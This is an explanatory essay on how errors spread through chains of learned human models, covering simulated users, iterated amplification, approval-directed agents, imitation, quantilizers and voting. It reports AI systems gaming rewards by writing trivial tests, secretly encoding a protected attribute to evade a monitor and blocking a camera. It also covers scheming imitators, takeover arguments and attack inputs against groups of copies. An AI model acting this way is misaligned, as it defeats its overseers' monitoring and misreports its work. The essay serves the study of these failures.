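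Splitting a task among agents can also hurt performance when no error passes from one agent to the next. In PlanCraft, a planning test based on the game *Minecraft*, a single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time, while teams succeeded between 17.0% and 34.6% of the time. One agent might look up a recipe that was already available and another might check an inventory that everyone could see, leaving less of a fixed computing budget for the task. In financial analysis, where agents could study different documents at once, a coordinated team succeeded 63.1% of the time and a single agent 34.9%.

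### Simulated users and model judges

One chain of human models is already common in AI development. A user simulator predicts what a customer would say, the assistant responds, and a judge model predicts what a person would think of the conversation. If the judge's scores are used for training, errors in both models can change how the assistant behaves with real customers.

Some errors by the simulator raise the agent's score. *UserProxyBench* (2026), which scores simulated users separately from the agents they talk to, gives the example of a customer who volunteers a phone number before the agent has asked. The agent then no longer has to find out what it needs, which was part of the task. The program that checks the final result doesn't detect this error, and *UserProxyBench* found that the simulators' most common failure was almost undetectable from the agent's reward.

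*ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often successes involve this kind of failure. The study tested simulated customers in retail, airline and travel-booking tasks. An agent succeeded if it completed the task. A judge model separately checked whether the simulated customer had followed its instructions, for example by not inventing facts and not ending the conversation early. The paper calls a success "illusory" if the simulated customer broke any of its instructions.

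With five existing kinds of simulator, between 48.1% and 60.6% of successes were illusory. Many came from simulated customers who revealed key information too early or gave up their conditions when the agent struggled. An agent that succeeded in 50 of 100 conversations may therefore have done so under the intended conditions in only about 25.

The agent might still have succeeded in some of the others if the simulator had behaved properly, so the illusory share isn't the share of wrong results. The simulator is also judged on whether it follows its instructions, rather than on whether it is realistic. A real customer might well give a phone number without being asked, so a simulator that never made this mistake could follow its instructions perfectly and still differ from the people it stands in for.

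The researchers' simulator, also called ARGUS, keeps the customer's remaining goals in an explicit list and updates it with a few fixed operations, such as adding a goal or removing a completed one. A language model then writes the customer's next message. This lowered the illusory share to 33.6%. But ARGUS is itself a small pipeline, and Zheng and colleagues note that a mistake in updating the list can carry over into the message, because no step checks the list first.

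With Qwen3-MoE-235B simulating the customers, ARGUS made them better behaved, which raised the agent's success rate from 50.4% to 64.4% in retail tasks but lowered it from 47.2% to 42.4% in airline tasks. A flawed simulator can make a task too easy by giving away information, or impossible by dropping a goal. Developers therefore can't correct for the simulator's flaws by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

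The same Qwen model also served as the agent and the judge, so shared errors could affect all three roles. The judge's scores didn't obviously favour its own model. Among the ordinary simulators in the retail tasks, one based on Mistral's much smaller model received a higher behaviour score than the Qwen one (76.6 against 73.1). Zheng and colleagues report that the judge's scores agreed closely with those of human experts, although these were the researchers themselves.

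They warn that training an agent only on task success could teach it to exploit a simulator's weaknesses. For instance, if simulated customers usually drop their demands when an agent stalls, the agent might learn to stall. The agent stayed fixed in this study, so the warning is a prediction, but over-optimisation of reward models is the same kind of problem.

Tests with real people suggest that the simulator and the judge can err in the same direction. Zhou and colleagues found that agents usually succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people. They also had language models rate conversations that real customers had already rated. GPT-5.1 overrated the agent by 18% of the rating scale overall, and by more on how human it seemed. Since the judge rated the same conversations as the real customers, its overrating adds to any inflation caused by easier simulated customers.

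Choosing the best model for one role doesn't ensure good performance in the other. Claude 3 Haiku came closest to the human ratings, with an average error of about 22% of the scale, but it was one of the less realistic customers. GPT-5.1 was among the more realistic customers, but its average rating error was about 28%.

The most encouraging test of the whole chain is still the study by Dou and colleagues. When simulated users replaced real ones, the judge's scores followed human ratings slightly less closely for maths tutoring and clearly less closely for help with documents, but the chain still ranked assistants fairly well. *MirrorBench* (2026), a benchmark of how human-like simulated users are, notes that both tasks are narrow.

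### Iterated amplification

Some proposals for training advanced AI use a human model in a longer chain, where each version of a system helps train the next. The best known is iterated amplification. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed it for tasks that are too hard for a person to demonstrate or judge, such as designing a city's transit system.

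A person, H, receives a difficult question and breaks it into easier ones. Copies of an AI system, X, answer those, and H combines the answers. Developers then train X to give the combined answer directly, so that its next version can help H with harder questions. To save H's time, they also train a human predictor, H′, to choose the easier questions and combine the answers as H would. Most of the training data for X then comes from H′ working with earlier versions of X.

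Four processes run at the same time:

1. H answers some questions with the help of X, and the developers record each decision.
2. H′ learns to predict those decisions.
3. H′ answers many more questions with the help of X.
4. X learns to give the answers that this process produced.

The first version of X answers at random, so H initially gets no useful help. X first learns to copy the answers H can give alone, then those that need one level of help, and so on. H′ must also keep learning, because it predicts how H would respond to X's answers, which keep changing. If the developers trained H′ only once, it would soon be predicting H's reactions to answers H had never seen. Christiano and colleagues used an average of recent versions of the models to produce the training answers, which seemed to make training more stable.

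They tested the method on five computational puzzles, replacing the person with a hand-written program. In one puzzle, a fixed shuffle rearranges 64 items, and X has to say where an item ends up after a given number of shuffles. H can work out where an item is after 32 shuffles by asking X where it is after 16, and then where an item in that position would be after another 16.

Errors can accumulate quickly in this puzzle, because each doubling of the number of shuffles requires two correct answers. If X answers questions about 4 shuffles correctly 99% of the time, and one wrong answer spoils the result, the combined answers will be right 98% of the time for 8 shuffles, 96% for 16 and 92% for 32. The error rate roughly doubles at each level, so g is about 2. Mistakes by H′ or in training X would raise the error rate further.

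In practice, the combined answers at each level were only slightly less accurate than the answers from X they relied on, and X was always slightly less accurate than the combined answers it was learning to copy. The method solved all five puzzles with only modestly more training than a system that learned from the correct answers. One likely reason is that X could keep improving on the easy questions while it learned the harder ones, so fewer errors carried over to the harder ones.

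The puzzles also gave H reliable facts. When H sent a query about where a single shuffle would move an item, it received the correct answer from the puzzle instead of a prediction from X. In a puzzle about finding the shortest route through a network, H could check whether a suggested first step connected to the starting point. If it didn't, H returned a question mark instead of an answer. This check works like the checker in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* and stops some wrong answers from becoming training data.

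Predicting H also took relatively little data. H′ learned from 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program, while learning the puzzles directly took tens of millions of examples. But the program followed fixed rules, unlike people. Christiano and colleagues said that their experiments gave no evidence about whether people can break real problems into useful parts, or whether a model could learn how they do it. They expected that modelling a real person might require a high-quality language model. Such models now exist, but they still differ systematically from the people they simulate, and a question about the best transit system has no built-in fact to check an answer against.

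### Imitations of imitations

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines imitative amplification as repeatedly training a model to imitate a human who has access to that model. After the first round, the model is therefore imitating a person who relied on an imitation.

A perfect imitation of a good person would act as that person does. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the risks of advanced AI, calls this the central interesting idea in Christiano's approach, but doubts that it holds when the copy is imperfect. He uses D for the degree of imperfection that a scheme allows, and calls the resulting copies D-imitations and copies of a system made up of them DD-imitations. The scheme would interest him in practice only if both kinds of copy preserved the goodness of the person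 imitated.

Whether errors grow along the chain depends on how the models are imperfect. Yudkowsky would largely trust a copy of Christiano that behaved exactly like him but was slightly less intelligent. He would not trust a copy that had merely convinced a human judge that it was human, because it could differ in any way the judge couldn't detect. He gives the example of a program that solves a Rubik's Cube, as requested, but also makes the computer's memory send out mobile phone signals. Testing whether it solves the cube would not reveal the signals.

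He also argues that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, it is harder to build a program that plays Go exactly like a particular master than one that beats him. A system that imitates people well enough might therefore be dangerously powerful before anyone had a safe way to train it. Later evidence from Zhou and colleagues fits the first part of this argument. They found that, outside OpenAI's GPT series, models with greater general ability didn't reliably simulate customers more realistically.

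Replying to the objections, Christiano agrees that perfect imitation would avoid the problem of hidden side effects, but he thinks it implausible and doesn't rely on it. He aims to train imperfect copies that don't pursue harmful goals, even if they "mess up all over the place". Being less intelligent should not make them less safe, though he accepts that their mistakes might make them too incompetent to be useful. His idea of reliability amplification, which combines several unreliable copies into a more reliable one, addresses part of that further problem.

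Christiano is in effect hoping for a form of graceful degradation in which copying errors reduce what the system can do without changing what it tries to do. Yudkowsky sees no reason to expect errors to affect only ability. Both could be right about different kinds of error. In the formula for chained errors, the question is whether g is below 1 for harmful tendencies. It would be if slightly flawed copies helped people find and correct the copies' flaws, but not if they passed the flaws on or concealed them.

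Yudkowsky's other main objection applies even when every copy is good. He imagines a huge bureaucracy of people who each work for one day, pass messages and never see the overall plan. Their good intentions might have no effect on that plan, because none of them would understand it. Christiano replies that his argument doesn't assume that good parts make a good whole. He wants to start with weak agents that aren't optimising for anything harmful, and combine them in ways that add ability without adding harmful optimisation. He agrees that good agents could still carry out a harmful process together, and says that the disagreement is about how far people can divide up intellectual work. He proposes settling it with experiments on simple tasks.

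A predictor's average accuracy would be a poor measure of either danger. Yudkowsky supposes that the bureaucracy sends a quadrillion messages and that corrupting a billion of them is enough to control the result. A predictor that was wrong about only one message in a million could then be disastrous, and detecting those errors would take an enormous number of comparisons with real people. Christiano thinks a mathematical solution could greatly reduce that number.

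For finding harmful behaviour, Christiano places more hope in two other methods. The first is informed oversight, in which a more capable system examines a weaker one's actions with some insight into how the weaker one produced them. The second is a set of techniques for finding situations in which a system would behave very badly, or for showing that none exist. He considers both hard problems, and says that if either turned out to be impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

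## Choosing what to predict so that errors do less harm

Christiano hopes that imperfect copies of people will be less useful than the originals but no more harmful. Whether this holds depends partly on what developers have a model predict. A system can infer a person's goals and search for the best way to achieve them. It can instead take the action it predicts the person would approve of, or do what it predicts the person would do.

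The scheduling assistant in the earlier example could cancel a colleague's hospital appointment to make room for a meeting. An assistant that pursues its user's goals may do this if its model of her goals includes her liking for early meetings but not how much she cares about her colleague's health. An assistant that predicts her approval has to estimate how she would rate cancelling a hospital appointment, and even a crude model should predict a low rating. An assistant that imitates her would probably email the colleague to ask about next week, though it might also copy her mistakes, such as her habit of forgetting to attach the agenda.

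This example favours approval and imitation, because almost any model of a person would identify the worst action. The designs are harder to compare when the model is wrong about the act itself.

### Approval-directed agents

Christiano proposed approval-direction in *Approval directed agents*, an essay on Arbital, which was a website for explaining technical subjects. He imagines an overseer, Hugh, and an AI agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

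If Arthur plays chess this way, he makes the moves that Hugh would think are good, which may not be the best ones. Arthur's decisions are therefore limited by the less able of the two. Christiano answers that Hugh's ratings are mostly hypothetical, so Arthur can predict what Hugh would say with several hours, a team of assistants and the benefit of hindsight, even for a decision that takes a fraction of a second. Very long reflection might change Hugh's priorities in surprising ways, so Christiano suggests predicting what Hugh would say after a few hours, which is also easier.

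Christiano claims that such an agent would "fail gracefully". If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions only superficially, he argues, Arthur would work half-heartedly but would not aggressively pursue a distorted version of Hugh's values. Someone would soon notice the problem, unless Hugh had deliberately approved of actions that concealed it. An agent with a wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to hide the error, since people who found it would change the goal.

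The example is convincing about carelessness but less so about bias. If Hugh consistently prefers reports that sound confident, Arthur will write confident reports, and may do so very well. Hugh could also approve of concealment without meaning to, because a report that leaves out a problem can look better to a hurried reader than one that mentions it.

In a later essay on Arbital, Christiano groups approval-directed agents with imitators and with systems that learn a person's short-term preferences. He calls them all act-based agents because they depend on what a person thinks of an act rather than on long-term goals. He writes that a model needs only the vaguest understanding of people to predict that they wouldn't kill the user, approve of the killing or want it done. He compares the correct interpretation of a person's preferences to the centre of a large crater. A system that starts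 anywhere inside the crater will do things like consult the user and avoid manipulating them, which will help to correct its remaining errors.

Yudkowsky doubts that a model would generalise this way. As Christiano reports the objection, the model might learn that people approve of whatever maximises expected utility, but get the details of "utility" slightly wrong. It might then predict approval for a disastrous action because that action scores highest on the wrong measure. Christiano replies that this would be an obviously bad prediction of a human, so the question is how hard it would be for a system to detect that the prediction is bad, or at least uncertain. That seems right, but the crater argument then depends on the model detecting when its predictions are uncertain, and learned models often make errors with high confidence.

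### When the agent finds what the model overrates

Ryan Carey, commenting on the essay, notes that the argument works for actions people ordinarily take. An agent that searches for the highest predicted approval may leave that range and find an action the model badly overrates, even if most of the model's predictions are good, as in the earlier example of choosing among 1,000 actions.

Christiano had already suggested a possible answer in his essay on approval-directed agents, where he proposed making the agent's internal decisions approval-directed too. Arthur would then choose which calculations to perform, and which options to look for, by predicting whether Hugh would approve. Hugh wouldn't approve of a search for actions that he would misjudge, so Arthur wouldn't carry one out.

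This deals with an agent that searches for errors in the ratings, but it does less about errors that arise by chance. An overrated action can still have the highest expected rating even if the agent never searched for it. Predictions of what Hugh would think of each internal step can also be wrong. Christiano thinks the most important open question about the design is probably whether an intelligent approval-directed agent can work without goal-directed behaviour inside it. He guesses that the answer depends on how AI develops.

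The rating scale matters as well. In another of his examples, Arthur must decide whether to drive over a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. He also thinks that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Suppose Hugh instead gives a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.9 and a crossing that ends in collapse −100. The expected rating of crossing is then

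0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01,

and Arthur takes the detour. His beliefs about the bridge haven't changed. A system that predicts only which action a person would call best loses the information about how bad the others are, which it needs whenever it is uncertain.

The timing of the rating also matters. Suppose the scheduling assistant could send its user a misleading summary that made her happy with a badly chosen meeting. Training it to get high ratings after the event would reward the misleading summary. If it instead predicts how she would rate the plan beforehand, knowing what the plan involves, the summary would count against the plan. Pride can work in a similar way. Someone who takes pride in being honest won't usually trick a friend they admire into believing they are honest, because they can already imagine what the friend would say about the trick.

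This protection doesn't rely on iterated amplification, so it could be useful even if long chains of human models don't work. But an AI system's imagined friend is a learned model, so it can be wrong, and it may be little help with a plan that involves technology the real person has never heard of.

### An experiment with approval

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a training method that separates an overseer's approval of an action from the action's later results. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise its rewards over all the remaining steps of a task, so it can reinforce an early action that makes cheating easier later. With MONA, the agent maximises only the reward for its current step. That reward includes the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be in future, and the overseer must not base the estimate on what happened next.

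In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. The researchers rewarded the tests for being correct but not for being thorough. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were easy to pass, for example by giving every test the same correct output. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote much better programs.

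MONA also prevented unwanted behaviour that emerged under ordinary training in two other tasks. Under ordinary training, a model reviewing loan applications learned to encode the applicant's nationality secretly, which let it use the information without alerting a monitor, and an agent in a simple grid simulation learned to block a camera so that it could score twice.

The results support part of Christiano's claim. MONA could work well even when the overseer's estimates of future usefulness were noisy, which suggests that performance doesn't collapse as soon as approval becomes inaccurate. But the cheating could return when approval depended on outcomes, even though the agent still maximised one step at a time. The language-model tasks also had only two steps, and the method doesn't address cases where the overseer overrates a single action. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a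 chatbot that tells users what they already believe. They also show that the agent still has an incentive to influence whoever provides the approval, for instance by making a bad action look promising.

An agent limited by its overseer's judgment won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't understand. The researchers did not recommend the method for early 2025 systems, because they thought the potential harm from those systems was still limited.

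### Imitation and the block-stacking problem

An imitator doesn't search for a high score, so it seems to avoid overrated actions altogether. *Against mimicry*, Christiano's essay on Arbital, says the main attraction of an imitator is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". Christiano thinks some common objections are manageable. For example, if the person is bad at a task, the system can imitate a person who has help from another AI. He is more worried about a system that can't do what the person does.

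In one thought experiment, a person teaches a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds, and the pile collapses the other 5%. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs 10 seconds. It can also knock them over just as the person does.

If the robot can't stack the blocks as fast as the person, its best imitation, by most measures, is to fail every time. The person fails in 5% of attempts but never takes 10 seconds to stack the blocks. The KL divergence from the person's behaviour is therefore ln 20, or about 3.0, for a robot that always fails, and infinite for one that always stacks the blocks slowly. Imitation does not degrade gracefully here, because a loss of speed alone reduces the success rate from 95% to 0%.

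People would want the robot to stack the blocks slowly, which the person never does. Christiano concludes that developers can't guarantee that an imitator will do only what they would do, and shouldn't want to. Asking a rater to score how well the robot reproduced the intended behaviour would solve this problem, but it would bring back the search for high scores.

Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* suggests a compromise in which the person adapts to the machine. Hugh, the person, and Arthur, the machine, both attempt a task, and an AI called Eva guesses which attempt is whose. Arthur's training rewards him for passing as Hugh. Hugh tries to pass as Arthur, but he must always complete the task. If the task is stacking blocks, Hugh would learn to stack slowly, and Arthur could then copy him.

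The method can teach Arthur only what he and Hugh can do in the same way. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, Arthur will not learn to move at all, even though each of them can move. Hugh also has to understand what distinguishes him from Arthur, so Eva must give usable feedback or explanations. Eva must also be able to tell success from failure, or Arthur could pass as Hugh without completing the task.

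In return, no part of the system searches for actions with particular effects on the world. Arthur's training depends only on Eva's guesses, and Hugh makes all the decisions about how to achieve the task. Hugh is very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so if Arthur did, Eva could use it as evidence that the attempt was his. That helps only with catastrophes Eva can recognise, because Arthur's training wouldn't penalise a harmful side effect that she can't detect.

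### Is imitation safe from the worst outcomes?

The block-stacking robot is useless but not dangerous. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that even very advanced imitators probably wouldn't cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they had. A system that took total control and accepted human extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and easy to tell from one.

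They answer six arguments against this view. Three concern a part of the imitator that might pursue aims of its own:

- Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that good prediction requires choosing what to pay attention to. The part that makes those choices might seize resources in order to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that its choices have only ever affected a calculation inside a computer. The simplest theory that fits its experience is that they affect nothing else, so it has no reason to try to control the outside world.
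- In 2023 Yudkowsky argued that a system able to simulate human planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter accept this, but point out that producing a plan during a calculation doesn't carry it out. Imitating people also requires only the kind of planning that people do, which is fairly good and a bit lazy.
- Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019 how a system might behave well during training so that it could pursue another goal later. Applied to an imitator, the scheming part would do nothing useful in training except approve the output of the part that imitates people. Cohen and Hutter expect training to wear it away or replace it with something simpler.

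The other three concern an imitator that learns the wrong explanation for what people do. David Krueger suggested that "do this optimally" may be a simpler rule than "do this as a human would". Cohen and Hutter answer that an advanced system could easily tell the two apart, because even very careful people don't take over the world to make sure they finish a task. Gwern Branwen imagined a language model that comes to treat its own output as the story of an AI taking over. But the author it imitates would be human, and wouldn't know a takeover plan that works in reality.

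Christiano argues that a predictor's hypotheses might include one in which intelligent beings elsewhere are generating its data and will insert a well-timed "mistake" to influence our world. Cohen and Hutter object that this hypothesis is needlessly complicated, because the beings would have to pick out our world from many others. A simpler hypothesis without the beings could explain the same data.

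Their replies to several of these arguments are persuasive, and the burden they place on anyone predicting a catastrophe seems fair. They are less certain of their reply about the scheming imitator, which they say is not conclusive and is complicated by some network designs. The basic premise also has a weakness. People have never taken total control, but they have never had an AI system's opportunities either, so records of human behaviour contain little evidence about what someone would do with far greater power.

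The conclusion is also narrow, because a car that imitates a driver can still leave the road, and an imitator that slowly loses track of a conversation can still give harmful advice. Cohen and Hutter consider imitators much less dangerous than agents that plan over long periods to maximise a reward, but many current chatbots combine the two.

### Staying close to an imitation of a person

Developers usually build a chatbot by taking a base model that predicts human text and training it to earn higher rewards. A penalty based on KL divergence discourages the chatbot from moving too far from the base model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows why this penalty may not keep the chatbot close to what people would do.

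Suppose a person would never delete a client's files, but the base model has seen too few similar situations to rule it out and gives it a probability of 0.1%. An agent that always deletes the files has an infinite KL divergence from the person, but its divergence from the base model is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. That is only slightly more than the 5.9 that comes from choosing the best of 1,000 answers.

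The problem can get worse over time. An ideal predictor updates on the agent's actions, so once the agent has done something unusual, the predictor assigns more probability to similar actions, and these then add little to the penalty. Cohen and colleagues prove that, after a simple event that has never happened before, an agent can follow a nearly reward-maximising policy while incurring only a limited total penalty over its lifetime. The limit depends on how much information it takes to describe the event, the reward and the agent's target level of reward, not on how safely the person behaved. Adding training data reduces the problem extremely slowly, because simple new events keep occurring.

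The proof is about an idealised predictor that no one could build, so the researchers also trained an agent against Mixtral-8x7B, a real language model. They found that the model tended not to rule out simple behaviours and that the agent exploited this. They describe the outcome as "not catastrophic, but it is bad". In theory, an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain could avoid the problem, but this method would also need approximations before anyone could test it.

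### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits the search directly. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *New paper* (2015) summarises her results. A quantilizer starts with a probability distribution over actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks the actions by predicted value, keeps the best fraction q and chooses from that fraction at random, in proportion to the original probabilities. It imitates the person when q is 1 and becomes an ordinary maximiser as q approaches 0.

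Keeping only a fraction q of the probability makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as before. The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the person's, for any measure of harm that is never negative, even one the designers hadn't thought of. In the earlier example with one disastrous action among 1,000, a maximiser chose the disaster every time, while a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would choose it one time in ten if all the actions were equally likely to begin with.

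That is still a high risk, but people take disastrous actions much less often than someone choosing at random would. If a person has a one-in-a-million chance of doing something disastrous in a given situation, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 has at most 100 times that chance, or one in 10,000.

However, the system has to learn the distribution of human actions, and the learned version will be slightly wrong. One measure of this error is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of actions. If the distance is 0.001 and the human probability of disastrous actions is 0.000001, the learned model could give those actions a probability of up to 0.001001. Multiplying by 100 gives an upper bound of about one in ten.

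| q | Limit with the exact human distribution | Limit when the learned distribution is off by 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 100 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | no useful limit |

These worst cases occur only if all the model's errors fall on disastrous actions and the system ranks those actions near the top. But even a distance of 0.001, which would be very small for a model of a person, weakens the guarantee a thousandfold. The guarantee weakens in proportion to the error, as graceful degradation requires, but so steeply that even a very accurate model may not be accurate enough.

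MIRI also notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Suppose the system makes two separate choices with q at 0.01, and only a particular pair of actions causes harm. Each action can be 100 times as likely as it would be if the person were choosing, so the pair can be 10,000 times as likely. If the harms from the two choices add up instead, the total expected harm is still at most 100 times the person's. Applying the method once to the whole sequence would also keep the limit at 100 times, but it would require a model of everything the person might do over the entire task.

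*When to use quantilization* argues that the method works best when hidden effects can only make an action worse than it looks, and when a modest improvement on what people do is enough. The designers must also have conveyed everything important through either the stated objective or the person's example. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good as well as bad, only plain imitation keeps a guarantee, because choosing from the top fraction of the person's actions may discard those with unseen benefits and keep the harmful ones.

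Developers could check the learned distribution in a given situation by drawing samples from it. If about three million independent samples included no disastrous action, developers could be 95% confident that the probability of one in that situation is below one in a million. They would need a reliable way to recognise a disastrous action, though, and would have to repeat the test in every situation where the risk might differ.

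## Reducing errors by combining several predictions

Another way to limit errors is to use several predictors for the same prediction and act on the majority answer. Computer engineers use this kind of redundancy to protect calculations from faulty parts. How well it works for learned human models depends mainly on whether the predictors make the same mistakes.

### What a majority vote can do

Suppose that three predictors answer a yes-or-no question, each is wrong 1% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong when at least two of them are, which has a probability of

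3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298,

or about 0.03%. Three times the computation has cut the error rate by a factor of about 33.

Now suppose that 30% of each predictor's failures are common to all three, perhaps because they learned from the same data. All three then fail together on 0.3% of cases, and a majority vote can't correct those. Chance overlaps among their other failures add about 0.015%. The majority still fails less often than a single predictor, but about ten times as often as it would if the failures were independent. Adding more predictors with the same shared failures would not reduce the 0.3%.

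| Predictors | Error rate, independent failures | Error rate, 30% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.31% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.30% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.30% |

Real failures don't divide so neatly into shared and separate ones. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses a smoother description, in which each model has a hidden score on each case and is wrong when the score falls below a threshold. If every model has the error rate e, and any two models' scores have the correlation ρ, the majority's error rate approaches

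Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) / √ρ)

as the number of models grows, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are wrong 5% of the time, like those in the scheduling assistant, the limit is 0.13% when ρ is 0.3, 1.0% when it is 0.5, and 3.3% when it is 0.8.

Voting can also make a prediction worse, as in the earlier example of a simulated colleague who was too agreeable, and average accuracy can hide this. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 90% of its samples on nine cases in ten, but in only 30% of its samples on the remaining, difficult cases. A single sample is right 84% of the time. A majority vote over many samples is right 90% of the time, but it is almost always wrong on the difficult cases, where a single sample was right 30% of the time. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the general rule that the accuracy of such a vote approaches the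 share of cases on which the model's most common answer is right.

### Reliability amplification

Iterated amplification needs a way to reduce errors, because it builds a strong system out of many decisions by weaker ones. *Iterated Amplification*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a model that behaves in unintended ways 1% of the time. If an answer combines ten of the model's decisions and any failure spoils the answer, the failure rate is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. A few more rounds of amplification would bring it close to 100%.

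Christiano uses the term "reliability amplification" for the problem of bringing this rate back down. He treats an unreliable agent as a random draw. With probability 1 − ε, the agent behaves well in every situation, and with probability ε, it works against its user. The aim is to combine several agents into a group whose probability of going wrong is much lower than ε.

In his scheme, three agents discuss a decision and each proposes an action. They then vote, and each may approve any number of the three proposals. The group chooses the proposal with the most approvals and breaks ties at random.

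If ε is 1%, two or more of the agents are bad only 0.03% of the time, so the main concern is a single bad agent, which occurs about 2.9% of the time. Choosing among the three proposals at random would pick the bad one in a third of these cases, so the group would fail about 1% of the time, the same as a single agent. The group does better only if the two good agents can recognise good proposals. If the group picks the bad proposal in only a tenth of these cases, the failure rate falls to about 0.3%. Even a small advantage over chance is useful, because developers can repeat the procedure with groups in place of single agents.

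Combining predictions is harder for a series of decisions. Suppose three agents are rearranging a week of meetings, and each has its own plan. One wants to clear Thursday by moving everything to Friday, and the group votes for its first move. If that agent then fails, the other two are left with a half-cleared Thursday and don't know why it was being cleared. Christiano concludes that the agents need to agree on a plan detailed enough for the others to continue without the agent that proposed it.

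### The conditions for reliability amplification

Processors that work correctly will agree because a calculation has one right answer, but questions about what to do often have many good answers. Christiano gives the example of an agent that picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. Three copies of it will propose three different answers about 97% of the time. Unless the copies with good answers can settle on one, nothing distinguishes the bad answer from the rest, and the error rate can't fall below 1%.

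The agents also need roughly equal abilities. A malicious superintelligence that deliberates with two well-meaning humans would have only one vote, but it could probably talk them into a bad decision. Even if it failed, it might tip the choice between their two proposals towards one with a flaw they couldn't foresee.

Finally, the agents must fail independently. Voting among three agents that always give the same response doesn't reduce errors. Christiano's definition rules out this problem by requiring a good agent to be good on every input. But real models tend to be reliable on most inputs and unreliable on particular ones, where a vote can increase the failure rate.

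Occasional random failures do less harm to a system trained by reinforcement on an overseer's approval than to an imitator. If one rating in a hundred is wrong, the average rating of an action changes by at most a hundredth of the scale, so a terrible action still gets a very low average. An imitator has no built-in averaging, so it can copy the one bad decision in a hundred.

Even when the conditions hold, the agents spend part of their time arguing, which leaves less for the task itself. Suppose that a round of reliability amplification divides the failure rate by R but lowers ability by Δ, while a round of capability amplification raises ability by Δ′ but multiplies the failure rate by R′. Repeating the two can improve both ability and reliability only if

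Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

The left side is the ability gained for each unit of reliability lost, and the right side is the ability lost for each unit of reliability regained. For example, suppose capability amplification adds 5 points of ability and multiplies the failure rate by 10, while reliability amplification loses 4 points. With logarithms to base 10, the left side is 5. If the failures are independent and R is 33, the right side is 2.6, so the scheme works. If 30% of failures are shared and R is only about 3, the right side is 8.4, and the scheme loses more ability than it gains. The loss would be greater in practice, because a second round of voting can't remove the shared failures that survived the first.

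Christiano thought it plausible, but by no means certain, that the condition would hold. He also expected the reliability of the human and the training process to limit how far the failure rate could fall.

### Inputs on which every copy fails

In *universality and security amplification*, a follow-up essay, Christiano imagines having an irresistible urge to destroy the world on one day in a million. A large group of his copies would be safe, because it would almost never have more than one affected member. But if a clever argument could reliably persuade him to sabotage the group, ten copies who read it would all become saboteurs. He calls such an input an attack. Security amplification is the problem of combining agents into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members.

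His approach splits the input so that no copy sees all of it. Suppose an agent fails whenever it reads a certain phrase. A separate copy could look at each word and answer questions about it, while other copies worked out how the words fit together from descriptions of their roles. The group might then understand the sentence without any copy having read the phrase. An attacker would have to write something that led the group to produce the phrase on its own, which ought to be harder.

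This works only if the smallest pieces are too simple to contain an attack. Christiano measures a query's complexity by how unlikely a person choosing queries at random would be to come up with it. The simplest pieces are then queries common enough for people to test. One person testing a query every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, would get through about 200,000 a year, and ten people would get through two million. He guesses that deliberately searching for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random testing, so it should be feasible to check the equivalent of 100 million random queries. He would feel fairly safe assuming that 100 million queries contain no attack, but not that 10³⁰ do.

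Splitting a task also destroys some abilities. A translator who never sees a whole French sentence will translate it badly, and after enough splitting the group may know no French at all. Predictions of people's behaviour could suffer too, because whether a colleague takes offence at an email often depends on the tone of the whole message, which copies that each read one phrase might miss. Christiano later added that this method can't solve the problem alone, although he still found the general approach plausible.

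### Do different models make different mistakes?

Using different language models instead of copies of one model should make their errors more independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how independent the errors are by counting how often two models that were both wrong had chosen the same wrong answer. They compared 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. The wrong answers matched 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 33% expected by chance, and 42% of the time on the second, compared with 13% by chance.

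Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so part of this agreement would occur even between models with nothing in common, but it weakens a vote just as much. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Choosing more accurate models therefore improves each vote but makes the votes less independent. In one pair, from Google and the company Writer, the models gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

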